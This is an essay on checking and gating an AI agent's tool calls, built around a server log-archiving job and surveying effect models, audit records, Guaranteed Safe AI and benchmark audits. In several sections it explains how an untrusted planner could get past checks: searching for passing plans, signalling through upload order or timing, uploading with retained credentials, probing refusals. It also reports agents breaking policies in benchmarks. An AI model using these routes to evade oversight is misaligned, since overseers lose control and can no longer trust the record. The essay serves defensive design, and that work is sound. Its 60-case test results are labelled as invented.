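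A trial run can't contain a message that leaves the machine, a payment or a disclosure, but it can sometimes postpone one. An email can wait in an outbox until the user approves the whole job, as long as no later step depends on the reply. In the log job, the comparison depends on the upload, so the trial needs an imitation of the storage service. The trial then shows only how the plan responds to the imitation, which may not simulate a dropped connection.

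A trial also covers only one run from one starting state, so it can't serve as an effect model once the files change. A preview can hide an error in the order of steps, so ETAS keeps intercepted writes in a program's type.

### Failed and uncertain calls

Suppose the connection drops during the 24th upload, and it is unclear whether the service stored the object. If each upload requires that no object already has that name, the gate can just try again. The second attempt either stores the file or fails because the name is taken. In the latter case, the gate compares hashes to check whether the first attempt succeeded.

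A repeated payment is more dangerous. Schrock's draft requires the gate to save a record of the exact action, with a unique identifier, before it sends anything. Each call then ends in one of three outcomes:

- *executed*, if the provider's authenticated answer shows that the effect occurred;
- *failed*, if such an answer shows that it didn't;
- *indeterminate*, if neither is established.

A timeout or an error on the company's side isn't enough to mark a call as "failed". If the gate crashes and finds an unfinished record when it restarts, it must treat the outcome as indeterminate, because the request may already have gone out. It must not repeat the call until the provider has confirmed what happened; confirmation from the planner isn't enough. Any money the gate had set aside for the call stays reserved. Under the travel contract's €2,000 limit, a €900 hotel booking without a reply would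 leave €1,100 to spend. If the provider has no way to look up an old request, the €900 could stay blocked until somebody phones the hotel.

When a job stops halfway, the company may want to undo the finished steps. An action that offsets an earlier one is called *compensation*. It is a call with its own effects, so it needs its own check, and it can fail. For example, deleting an archived object doesn't restore an older one that the upload had replaced. Rashidi cites a sandbox that reversed every failed group of actions in its developers' own tests, but a sandbox can restore only the state inside it. Among Zhong and colleagues' reports where the outcome is known, 40 percent describe losses that nobody could fully recover.

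A planner can reduce the need for compensation by running irreversible steps last. The log job does this with its deletions, but its uploads have to come first, and they disclose the data. The checker therefore has to approve the choice of files and bucket before anything runs.

### Records of what ran

After the job finishes, the company may have to show an auditor what the planner did. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) proposes a standard record for a single action, called a capsule. SCITT is a framework for publishing signed statements in logs that nobody can edit without detection. Like Schrock's, this is an Internet-Draft by one person. The recording software writes a capsule for every decision, including refusals, because records of successes alone can't show that the gate ever blocked anything. Each capsule that describes an effect gives it one of five statuses.

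| Status | Meaning for an upload | Evidence in the capsule |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | The gate hasn't sent the request | No hash of a reply |
| Dispatched | The gate has sent the request but seen no result | No hash of a reply |
| Confirmed | The gate has received a result | A hash of the actual reply |
| Failed | The tool has reported a failure | A hash of the failure reply, if there is one |
| Reverted | Somebody has undone the upload | A link to the earlier action |

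The capsule also records the source of the evidence for the effect. Direct observation by the gate ranks above a report from the software that ran the call.

A valid signature on a capsule shows that the holder of a particular key signed exactly these bytes, but Mih notes that it doesn't show whether the holder had any authority over the action. "Confirmed" also doesn't mean that the world is in the recorded state. If an attacker intercepts the upload and returns a forged success message, an honest gate will produce a properly signed capsule for an object that doesn't exist.

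Rhodes and Kang try to tie permission to the record of a job, which contains a contract setting out what the agent may do, a log of events, and the data needed to replay the job. A validator accepts the record only if each effect falls within the scope of a signed decision that the gate made beforehand, and no effect follows from a refused request. Each log entry must also contain a hash of the previous one, so that nobody can alter or remove an entry unnoticed. In a prototype on one machine, the scheme added about 2.7 milliseconds per job, which is 66 percent of the time of a very short job but only 4.4 percent for a batch of 50 run in parallel.

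Such a record shows that the gate allowed each recorded effect under the contract, but not that the contract should have allowed it. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that a harmful job can still produce a valid record if its contract permits harmful actions.

The record may also be incomplete. Rhodes and Kang prove an upper limit on an attacker's chance of producing a record that the validator accepts even though the job broke one of their guarantees. In simplified form, for a gate and recorder that are themselves intact, it is

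chance ≤ (chance of breaking the cryptography) + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃.

Here ε₁ is the chance that an effect occurs without entering the log, ε₂ the chance that the replay data omits an input, and ε₃ the chance of a fault in the recorder's clock. Good cryptography makes the first term tiny but does not reduce ε₁, ε₂ or ε₃, which depend on how the company runs its systems.

To keep ε₁ small, the Effector must be the only component whose credentials can change anything, and it must get a signed acknowledgement from the recorder before each change. The record is therefore complete only if every change goes through the gate. In the researchers' tests, the validator rejected all 10,000 records with altered entries and all 10,000 with changes that had skipped the gate, but the changes that skipped the gate still appeared in the log. If the planner has kept an old password to the bucket and uploads a 41st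 file directly, the log will contain only the other 40 uploads, all with valid signatures. To discover the extra upload, the company needs a source that the gate doesn't write, such as the storage provider's list of uploads.

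## Finding the effects that an accurate manifest still leaves out

The log job can lose every log even if every tool does exactly what its description lists, the checker has no bugs, and the gate runs only the calls the checker accepted. An administrator set the `archive` bucket to delete each object 30 days after it arrives, and nobody recorded this setting in the effect model.

| Day | What happens | Where the 40 logs are afterwards |
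|---|---|---|
| 0 | The planner uploads and compares the copies | Server and archive |
| 0 | The planner deletes the originals | Archive |
| 30 | The storage service deletes the expired objects | Nowhere |
| 45 | The auditor asks for one of the logs | Nowhere |

Each step's manifest was accurate. The uploads added 40 objects, the deletions removed 40 files, and the tools changed nothing else. The logs were lost only because the originals were deleted and the copies also expired. Either event alone would have left a copy of each log.

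The checker can reject this plan only if its model of what other systems may do includes the expiry, a rule still applies on day 30, and the check extends that far.

### Several steps together

A checker that follows a whole plan can find harmful combinations of actions within it, but some of the actions in a harmful combination may belong to another plan. Suppose one planner deletes old logs from the server because the archive has copies. To reduce the storage bill, a second planner deletes the archived copies because the originals are on the server. If both checks finish before either deletion starts, each check correctly confirms that another copy exists, but the two deletions together destroy the logs.

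The gate can prevent this by using reservations. Before it deletes an original, it records that the company now depends on the archived copy, and it refuses any other job that would remove that copy. This works only if every gate uses the same record. Jobs may also have to wait for one another, and an old reservation can block useful work until somebody clears it.

Combined disclosures are harder to control. One log might list customer numbers with visit times, and another might list the same numbers with names. Anyone who has both can work out who visited when. A rule can forbid this pair, but 40 files make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, and the second file may leave the server a year after the first. A coarser rule would let each recipient have files with names or files with visits, but never both. It would block many harmless uploads, and the gate would have to keep a record of everything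 each recipient has ever received.

### Reactions and delays

Other programs may respond to what the planner changes. If a monitoring program treats an empty log directory as a sign that the web service has crashed, it will restart the service after the last deletion and disconnect the company's customers. Causal laws can describe indirect effects like this one, but the model's author has to know that the monitoring program exists. The company can look through the scheduled jobs and the programs that read the directory on its own server, but not on the provider's machines. If the company doesn't know what reacts to a resource, it can refuse all changes to that resource, but then the disk stays full.

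Somebody has to decide how far ahead the checker should look for delayed effects. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends a proposal for putting mathematical guarantees around powerful AI systems, describes a way to keep this period short. An advanced controller runs a system only while a simpler backup controller could still return it to safety. The checker then has to look only about two steps ahead, because the backup can take over at the next step.

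This suits a system that somebody controls continuously, such as a power grid. The log planner has finished long before day 30, and no backup controller can recreate a deleted file. The company could get a similar benefit by moving the originals to a holding directory and deleting them only after someone has checked the archive on day 31. But until then, the 6 GB would stay on the disk the job was supposed to clear.

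The gate could instead read the bucket's expiry setting and lock each copy for as long as the company must keep it. This adds to the storage bill and may prevent the company from erasing a customer's data early if the customer asks. In the design by Ciliberto and colleagues, the gate also keeps the contract in force between the planner's calls, when other systems may still be changing things. A contract covering the logs would have to stay in force for as long as the company must keep them, perhaps years after the planner's last call.

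### What a reader does with a message

At the end of the job, the planner might email the administrator. Its manifest accurately lists one 60-word message to one address. If the planner claims in the message that the backups are corrupt and asks the administrator to erase them, the email may do more damage than the 40 deletions.

A safe effect model of the email would have to cover everything the administrator might do after reading it. Administrators can change almost anything, so the checker would refuse every message. A commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Ammann doesn't claim that this is possible. She considers natural language too open a domain for formal safety rules. She also doesn't recommend the approach for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their actions average out reliably over a large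 group.

The company can use a narrower tool that sends only a fixed sentence, in which the gate fills in the number of files, their total size and the job's identifier from its own observations. The planner then can't invent a problem with the backups, but it also can't tell the administrator that one of the logs contains signs of a break-in.

If the planner needs to write freely, the company can limit what the reader is able to do. For example, a clerk who can't change any systems could receive the message, or the administrator's own deletions could go through the same gate. The first option delays the response to a real emergency. The second works only for actions that have a gate, and administrators usually keep some emergency access that bypasses the gate.

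A person can also review each message before it goes out, but a misleading message may mislead the reviewer too. A checker can do some of the reviewer's work, such as comparing the number of files in the message with the gate's record. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, distinguishes this kind of check, which compares an output with a stated specification, from establishing that a diagnosis is correct or a legal brief is sound. Koomullil doesn't attempt the second kind, which requires a formal description of the outside world.

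### What permitted choices reveal

A planner can disclose information without sending it to anyone, as in the earlier plan, where the choice of which of two public files to upload depended on a private note about a merger.

The formal idea for ruling this out is *noninterference*, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced. According to SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, one part of a system doesn't interfere with another if none of its actions can influence what the other part later sees. For a plan π, let s ~ t mean that the starting states s and t differ only in private data, and let out(π, s) be everything an outside observer sees when π starts from s. The condition is then

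for all s and t, if s ~ t, then out(π, s) = out(π, t).

If the note contains "merger" in state s but not in state t, the observer sees one file arrive when the plan runs from s and the other when it runs from t, so the plan fails.

The condition compares two runs, so a list of forbidden actions can't express it. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* makes this point about security properties in general. A runtime monitor can observe one permitted upload, but not what the plan would have done with a different note. A checker that has the whole plan can compare its possible runs, but this takes more work because a plan with 20 paths has 400 ordered pairs of paths. Labeling data and the branches that depend on it is an approximation that takes less work.

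Strict noninterference would also forbid many useful actions. When an airline's agent reads a private booking record and pays a refund, the customer learns something about the record from the payment. The airline therefore has to list the disclosures it will accept, and this list can also contain mistakes.

Checking the plan isn't enough if the planner read the private note before writing it, because its choice of plan may already depend on the note. One remedy is to keep the secret from the planner. In the travel contract of Ciliberto and colleagues, the gate holds the client's passport. The agent can ask the gate to send the passport to the consulate but never receives its contents, so the agent's choices can't depend on them. This doesn't help with an agent that has to read private emails to answer them.

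The other remedy is to leave the planner fewer choices. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that a proposed solution is the only correct one. The planner can then only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. If this is too strict, the checker can put an upper limit on the information that the choice of solution could carry.

For the log job, a checker that accepts the 40 uploads in any order permits 40! orders. The planner could use the order alone to send up to log₂(40!) ≈ 159 bits to someone watching the uploads, enough to reveal a 128-bit encryption key. Requiring alphabetical order reduces this to zero. The timing of the uploads can still carry information unless the gate sets the schedule, and a planner that can decline a job every night can send up to 365 bits a year by choosing when to do so. Permitting only one plan also prevents the planner from looking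 for a faster or cheaper one.

### Commands that can do anything

The effects of a shell command depend on a program that the planner writes. No software can correctly decide, for every such program, whether it will ever delete an order record. This follows from *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to properties of what programs compute, rather than how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

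The argument for the order records is short. Take any program P that has no access to them, and put it in front of a deletion:

```
run P
delete one order record
```

The combined program deletes a record if and only if P finishes. Software that always answered the company's question correctly could therefore determine whether any P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. A real computer has finite memory, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it, but it has far too many possible memory states for a checker to search.

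The theorem applies only to a checker that accepts every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. A company can give up one of these requirements, and each choice has a price:

- **Accept fewer programs.** A typed plan whose only loop runs through a fixed list always finishes if its tools do, but some jobs don't fit such a language.
- **Allow "don't know" as an answer.** If the gate refuses every program that the checker can't decide, it will refuse some harmless ones. If it sends them to a person, that person has to read the code, and long scripts are hard for people too.
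- **Bound the effects instead of predicting them.** A sandbox without access to the order records makes the question unnecessary, but any program that legitimately needs those records then fails.

A filter that searches commands for forbidden words can let a forbidden action through, so the company can't rely on it to stop a planner that keeps trying.

### A planner that searches for plans that pass

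If the planner is untrusted, a gap in the effect model can't be dismissed as rarely important, because the planner chooses which cases the checker receives.

Suppose one in every 100 plans that pass the check does harm that the model omits. If the planner submits the first passing plan it finds, the chance of harm is 1 percent. Now suppose it compares 200 passing plans and submits the one that best achieves its goal, and that harmful plans always achieve the goal better than harmless ones. The planner will then pick a harmful plan whenever the 200 include at least one, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent.

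A plan can easily score better when it causes harms that the model omits, because precautions cost money and take time. If the company asks the planner to keep the storage bill low, a bucket that deletes everything after 30 days scores well. The planner can choose it without aiming to delete the logs, or even predicting that they will be deleted. The checker rejects savings that cause harm it can detect, so the savings that remain are more likely to depend on something missing from the model. The airline agent that upgraded a booking in order to cancel it found such a gap in a written policy without an attacker's help.

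In Koomullil's tests of an agent's file operations, a proof checker tested each proposed action against stated conditions and blocked 67 percent of the injected unsafe actions, compared with 28 percent for a list of forbidden text patterns. The proof checker didn't block any legitimate deletions or similar actions. It made no logical mistakes, but it missed the 95 percent target that Koomullil had set in advance because the conditions were incomplete. The records of the missed actions showed which conditions to extend, so these gaps are easy to close. But a planner that keeps searching would go on to other gaps, so a rate measured on a fixed set of injected actions may be too optimistic for such a planner.

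Capable models find routes that a system's designers didn't know about. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network without planting a way in, and two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the network lacked the human defenders a real company might employ.

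When the checker refuses a plan, its error message helps an honest planner repair the plan, but a series of these messages also shows which changes make a plan pass. The company can limit the number of attempts and have someone read the refused plans. A very low limit would stop a lot of honest work, since more than half of the plans in one of Soteria's tests failed at the first attempt. Ciliberto and colleagues prevent one kind of repeated attempt in the travel contract. The gate records the language model's first rating of a hotel and returns the same rating if the agent asks again with the same evidence, so the agent can't keep asking until the model happens to answer 7.

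Where the effect model is weakest, the company can also make decisions itself instead of leaving them to the planner. If it chooses the bucket and the storage period, the planner can't put the logs at risk to lower the bill, but the planner also can't find a cheaper arrangement that would have been safe.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

The disagreement over whether anyone can list all the relevant effects is part of a larger dispute. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of systems with three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI system and its surroundings may develop, a *safety specification* states what is acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model should include all potential future effects relevant to the specification, over-approximating them if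 feasible, but it can leave out everything else.

This is the condition R ⊆ M applied to the whole relevant world instead of a single tool. For the log job, such a model could ignore the colour of the server but would have to include the bucket's expiry setting. The definition makes omitting the setting an error but doesn't provide a way to discover the omission.

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that such models aren't available for the dangers that matter most. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and in his view the models that connect those symbols to physical and social systems are rough approximations. He doubted that anyone could model a human body or the spread of misinformation precisely enough, or collect the data such a model would need about the starting state. He therefore didn't expect strong guarantees about how AI systems behave in the physical world in the near future.

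Agustin Martinez Suñe objected to Dickson's claim that the proposal's advocates mostly expect to guarantee failure rates of zero. A specification can itself contain probabilities, so a guarantee might put an upper limit on the chance of harm. Ammann, who co-wrote the paper with Dalrymple, adds that an over-approximation can be enough. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may support a safety proof without complete data about the starting state.

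The two sides also disagree about viruses. In her reply, Ammann describes Dickson's position as requiring a simulation of an entire body at the molecular level, and she proposes a coarser test. For each protein in the virus and each protein on the surface of human cells, a model would determine whether the pair could let the virus into a cell. If no pair could, the virus can't infect a human. The test would reject some helpful gene therapies, and Ammann acknowledges that it is too hard for current methods. Passing it also wouldn't show that a piece of DNA is safe, since a sequence might cause harm without infecting anybody.

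Zac Hatfield-Dodds is sceptical even of the coarser models and would like to see a demonstration. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says one biological proposal would require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Commenting on Ammann's reply, he dismisses the claim that anybody can build over-approximations that are both sound and informative enough to be useful. He also objects that advocates use well-understood, closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of AI in general to argue that they are important.

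Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the paper, responds differently in the same discussion. He would have a biosafety board approve a list of DNA sequences, and a gate on each synthesis machine would refuse to make any others. The proof then has to cover only the machine and its gate, which is far easier than predicting how a sequence affects a body. The board becomes responsible for judging the biology, and a researcher with a useful new sequence has to wait for approval.

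Omohundro's proposal is the most convincing of these replies because it doesn't need the model that Dickson considers out of reach. It also guarantees less, since it would show that the machine makes only approved sequences, but not that every approved sequence is safe.

Some researchers hope that AI systems will learn the missing world models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a predictive model and a symbolic version of it that a program can analyse, and cites earlier work on measuring the error between a learned model and its environment. Yu (2026) warns in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions alone don't show that such a model is safe, because errors in observation, memory, planning or feedback can still lead to unsafe decisions. A planner that searches for high-scoring plans may also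 favour the situations in which the model is wrong, so a low average error is weak evidence that the model is accurate for the plans the planner will submit.

### ARIA's change of direction

The largest test of these ideas in the discussion is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public research funder. It started in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. Its original aims were to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper that checks its outputs.

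In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why the programme cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for this purpose. General models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the required abilities would soon arrive without ARIA's help. The programme later dropped a planned call for applications that control physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, AI progress had also disproved the hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available.

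Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple is a technical adviser. Ammann adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The £18 million went to open-source tools that let AI agents write formal models and proofs, and the first applications are in cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

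In its latest call, ARIA is seeking teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The first cut-off is 31 October 2026. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each verified system. Applicants must state their assumptions and the kind of attacker they have in mind.

ARIA didn't say it made the change because the models of physical systems had failed, so the change doesn't prove the critics right. But it moves the programme towards using AI to write formally verified software, which Hatfield-Dodds already supported, though not as a substitute for work on AI safety. Physical systems remain a later ambition, and some early projects on them continue, but the programme has put off the kind of demonstration that would do most to settle the dispute.

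Ammann's plan also acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, the risk of error concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme is therefore funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases. Such tools, if they work, might have alerted someone to the expiry setting before the log job ran.

### Where a complete list is plausible

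A complete list of effects is plausible when the tools have a fixed set of operations, one organisation controls everything that can react to those operations, and the rules concern facts that a program can observe. An operating system's core can meet these conditions. Ammann cites seL4, a small verified core, as one of the components that withstood sustained attacks by testers in a US defence research programme, including tests on a crewed helicopter. The proofs were about software and didn't guarantee a safe landing.

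Most jobs have both closed and open parts, and the log job is a fairly typical mixture.

| Question | Who can give a complete answer? |
|---|---|
| Which files can the deletion tool remove? | The company, from the account's permissions |
| Which programs react when the log directory is empty? | The company, if it controls all the software on the server |
| When will the bucket delete the copies? | The company, if the provider reports its settings accurately |
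| Who at the provider will read the logs? | Perhaps the provider, but not the company |
| What will the administrator do after reading the planner's report? | Nobody |

For the first three questions, the company can reasonably ask for a proof and refuse the job without one. For the fourth, it can remove customers' names before the upload or encrypt the files with a key the provider doesn't have, although losing the key would mean losing the logs. For the last, it can restrict the report to figures the gate has checked and let the administrator open the logs if anything looks wrong.

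## Testing the checker and judging whether it is good enough

Suppose the company has built a checker for the log job and wants to know whether it can let the planner delete files unattended. The company has to measure how often the checker accepts harmful calls and how often it refuses good ones, along with several other things. No single score is enough, because a checker could eliminate the first kind of error by refusing every call, or the second by accepting every call.

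| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Harmful actions accepted | Harmful calls that ran, out of all the harmful calls the planner requested |
| Good actions refused | Harmless calls that the checker refused, out of all the harmless calls the planner requested |
| Tasks completed within the rules | Tasks finished without a violation, out of all tasks, including abandoned ones |
| Effects observed but not declared | Changes that appear after a call but not in its manifest |
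| Time and money | Added seconds and cost per task, including the time people spend on refused calls |
| Size of the trusted base | Lines of code in the checker and gate, number of effect models, and assumptions about other systems |

The first figure depends heavily on the test cases. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) builds scenarios that tempt an agent to break a policy. Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden calls in about 15 percent of them, even with the policy in its prompt. A specially trained guard reduced this to about 8 percent. Ordinary work contains fewer temptations, so neither percentage predicts how often a deployed agent would break a rule.

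*EPISTEME* (2026) describes a way to find undeclared effects in a coding agent's work. The agent declares a type for each call, such as a read-only experiment, and the surrounding software compares the declared type with the files that changed. In one example, an agent declared a text-editing command read-only, but the command changed a test file. The software keeps its records outside the agent's workspace, so the agent can't edit them.

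Checking individual calls can be very fast. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the median decision on a customer-service call took less than a millisecond, and the average running time changed by less than 7 percent. Writing a plan for the checker takes longer. In the airline tests by He and colleagues, the median planning time was 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per round of conversation, depending on the model.

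### Circular scores

Soteria's perfect conformance score is circular, because its monitor enforces the same rules that He and colleagues use to count violations. If they had deleted 23 of their 24 airline rules, the agent would still have scored 100 percent on the remaining one. The score confirms that the monitor works as designed, but it can't be used to detect a missing rule.

Effect models can have the same problem. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) scores agents by replaying their calls against each tool's declared effects. This takes little effort and needs no human labels, but if a declaration leaves out an effect, the scoring program will miss it too.

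A conformance score should at least come with the share of the policy that the rules cover. *PolicyGuard* (2026) divides one airline policy into 43 requirements and finds that 29 of them depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. A checker that examines only the arguments of each call could therefore score 100 percent while covering at most 14 of the 43 requirements.

### Judges, system states and held-back rules

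*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares several ways of judging 2,160 simulated conversations about airline bookings and shop orders. The benchmark judges each conversation by comparing the final database with a reference answer. Im also had a language model judge each transcript and two people label a sample of 120. The language model gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time when it judged a conversation twice, but it agreed with the database comparison in only 56.2 percent of conversations.

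In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent had changed data when it should have refused. The main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, passed all 11, with or without the policy in its prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, passed 6 without the policy and none with it. But with the policy, it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people had judged correct in every respect. A company that uses a model as an independent judge therefore needs to test it on cases that people have labelled.

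Human judgments are an imperfect standard too. The two annotators agreed on policy compliance in 65 percent of the sample at first, and in 74 percent after discussing the criteria.

The database comparison caught all 11 forbidden changes. So did a very simple program that checks only whether a task called for a change and whether one occurred. The program's result is nearly circular, because Im included a conversation among the 11 only if a change had occurred in a task that called for none. Across all 53 conversations in which people faulted the decision to change data or leave it alone, the simple program caught 24 and the database comparison caught 40.

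*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) scores a gate on airline tasks in both ways. Judged by its own rules, the gate let through no violations in 100 conversations. The researchers also compared each change with the benchmark's reference answers, which they hadn't written. By that measure, the gate reduced the share of conversations with a change that didn't belong by 19 percentage points (95 percent interval 8 to 30). The second result is better evidence because a gate with poor rules could have failed that test.

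Comparing final states can miss a forbidden route to the right result, as when the airline agent upgraded a booking to cancel it. The reference answers may also be wrong. According to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), a later version of the benchmark changed 29 of its 50 airline tasks, and its answers to two tasks under the same clause conflict, with one allowing a workaround and the other refusing it. For the log job, the comparison must also include network traffic.

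The company can also test the checker against a second set of rules that its developers don't see. Someone who hasn't seen the checker's rules writes this set from the same handbook. A run that passes the checker's rules but fails the second set suggests that a rule is missing or that someone misread the handbook. In *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), an independent rewrite of the rules exposed a bug in the program that produced the original labels, which had matched some completed actions with the results of unrelated calls.

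Rules that handle every known case may still do badly on new ones. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a safety rule for each unsafe case in a benchmark. They kept a compact set of rules that made all of those cases safe when added to the agent's instructions. They then generated 500 new cases for each set of tools. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 13 to 78 percent of the new cases still ended unsafely, depending on the tools. With GPT-5, tested on five sets of tools, the range was 7 to 13 percent. In some of these failures, the agent may have ignored a rule that applied, since the rules were only instructions.

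### Auditing the benchmark's tools

Benchmark results also depend on whether the simulated tools work as described. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) audited four benchmarks for this. They sent their first findings to three of the four benchmark teams in September 2026.

They write a contract file for each tool. Like the contracts for the log tools, it has preconditions, effects and frame clauses. It also lists the arguments that must affect the outcome, the conditions that must always hold, and the signal that a call has succeeded. Each clause cites the text it is based on, if there is any.

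For example, one tool adds data to a customer's phone line, and its description requires the line to be active. The contract therefore requires a call on an inactive line to return an error and change nothing. The auditors' program found a suspended line in the simulated records, called the tool and compared the records before and after. The tool had added 40 GB and billed the customer $80 because someone had disabled the check for an active line in the source code.

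Frame clauses were harder to write and test. The phone tool's description doesn't include a guarantee that everything else stays the same, so the auditors had to supply its two frame clauses themselves. Their notation also can't exclude a single record from a clause, so it can't express "no other reservation changes". In an early version of the program, 35 frame clauses never ran, and the auditors found this only when they searched for such gaps.

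| Benchmark | Tools in the main audit | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 3 | A tool reports successful changes but makes none, and the grader accepts the report as evidence |
| tau2-bench (customer service) | 19 | One tool adds data to suspended phone lines; another cancels a reservation without releasing the seats |
| AgentDojo (office and personal tasks) | 7 | One tool can't switch off a recurring payment, one drops the end time of a car rental, and one never emails an invitation |
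| MM-ToolSandbox (tasks with text and images) | 5 | A tool ignores the requested sort order |

The auditors later covered all 25 AgentDojo tools that change data, and found that at least 5 don't match their descriptions.

MedAgentBench's success rates for changing records range from 0 to 71 percent across 12 models, but they measure only whether the agent sent the right request. According to the benchmark's paper, the simulation doesn't store changes, but the agent receives a message that they succeeded.

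None of the reference solutions in tau2-bench's phone tasks triggers the defect, so the auditors constructed 1,120 runs in which the agent suspends the line, adds data and then resumes the line. The benchmark gave full marks to every run with the faulty tool and failed every run with the repaired one. It would also penalise a checker that correctly refused to add data to a suspended line in such a run. Because the runs were constructed, they show that the benchmark can make these scoring errors, but not how often it does.

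Soteria's airline and shop tasks come from tau2-bench, and the comparisons of CaMeL, TACIT and Elba used AgentDojo. The audit gives little reason to revise those results. The airline benchmark compares each agent's database with one produced by the same faulty cancellation tool, so the missing seats affect both equally. None of AgentDojo's standard travel tasks calls the faulty car rental tool. But the auditors' program misses many defects, so other faults may remain.

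### A test with 60 planted omissions

The company can measure its checker directly by planting undeclared effects and counting how many it catches. Suppose testers prepare 60 cases on a copy of the server with a test bucket, and get these invented results:

| Planted omission (ten cases of each) | Blocked before the call | Noticed afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manifest omits a deletion in the plan | 10 | 0 | 0 |
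| The manifest omits an upload in the plan | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| The tool secretly replaces an existing object | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| The tool secretly changes a file's permissions | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| The tool secretly sends a copy to a second address | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| The tool secretly sets the new object to expire | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The checker and gate together caught 54 of the 60, or 90 percent. The Wilson formula gives a 95 percent interval for such a share:

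(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.9, n = 60 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 80 to 95 percent. Catching 60 out of 60 would raise the lower end to only 94 percent. To raise it to 99 percent, the company would have to catch about 380 out of 380.

The checker blocked only 20 of the calls in advance, because it can't predict an effect that its effect model omits. The gate detected another 34 by comparing states after the call, which is too late to prevent a disclosure. Five of the six misses were expiry settings, and missing one of those could lose every log.

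The interval also assumes that the testers drew the 60 cases independently from a defined population of possible omissions. Ten variations on one idea may all pass or fail together. For this reason, *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026), which tests whether two benchmarks detect unwanted changes, doesn't estimate a rate. Bellibatlu and colleagues adjust for such overlap in one group of planted defects by counting 21 of them as about 15.

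Their own program caught only 11 of 44 planted defects in this kind of test. In 29 of the 33 misses, a clause covered the defect but no test call made it visible, and some of those defects may have had no effect. Testers should therefore confirm that each planted effect occurs before counting it as a miss.

The choice of omissions also matters. *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends having independent authors write the scenarios, because rules that run correctly may still be incomplete. *ActPlane* (2026) generates its test runs with a generator that has no access to the rule language or the systems under test. Shi and colleagues supply another category for the table: tools that use far more computing resources than their descriptions suggest.

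### How often good calls fail

The same test needs harmless cases, including some that look dangerous. Bellibatlu and colleagues' program wrongly flagged two of the five harmless cases they had designed to resemble defects. The airline gate refused none of the 49 correct changes replayed from the reference answers. By the Wilson formula, this result is still compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 7 percent.

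Small refusal rates add up over a long task. If the checker wrongly refuses 2 percent of calls and the refusals are independent, the chance of at least one wrong refusal in a 30-call task is 1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45 percent. The company also needs many test calls to estimate the rate well. If the checker refuses 6 of 300 harmless calls, the 95 percent interval is about 0.9 to 4.3 percent, so between 24 and 73 percent of 30-call tasks could be interrupted.

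Real refusals often aren't independent. In one of Im's conversations, a gate refused a legitimate change to an order five times. The order was pending, as the rules required, but that information appeared at character 950 of a message, and the gate's language model received only the first 800 characters. At a 2 percent refusal rate, a 30-call task has 0.6 refusals on average. If refusals always come in groups of five, they affect only 12 percent of tasks, but retrying doesn't help those tasks, so a larger share of them will probably fail.

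### Why the rates don't apply to an adaptive planner

The 90 percent figure is an average over omissions that the testers chose. A planner that learns from refusals can concentrate on expiry settings and avoid the four kinds of omission that the checker and gate always catch. If it finds a setting that gets through and uses it every time, the detection rate for its plans falls to zero, even though nobody has changed the checker.

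The Wilson interval accounts for chance in drawing 60 cases from the testers' list, but not for the difference between that list and the planner's choices. Repeated attempts also help a planner get past the checker, even if it learns nothing from them. If each attempt has an independent 90 percent chance of being detected, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of ten attempts goes undetected.

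The rate of wrongly refused calls may fall, because a planner can learn which forms of a harmless call the checker accepts.

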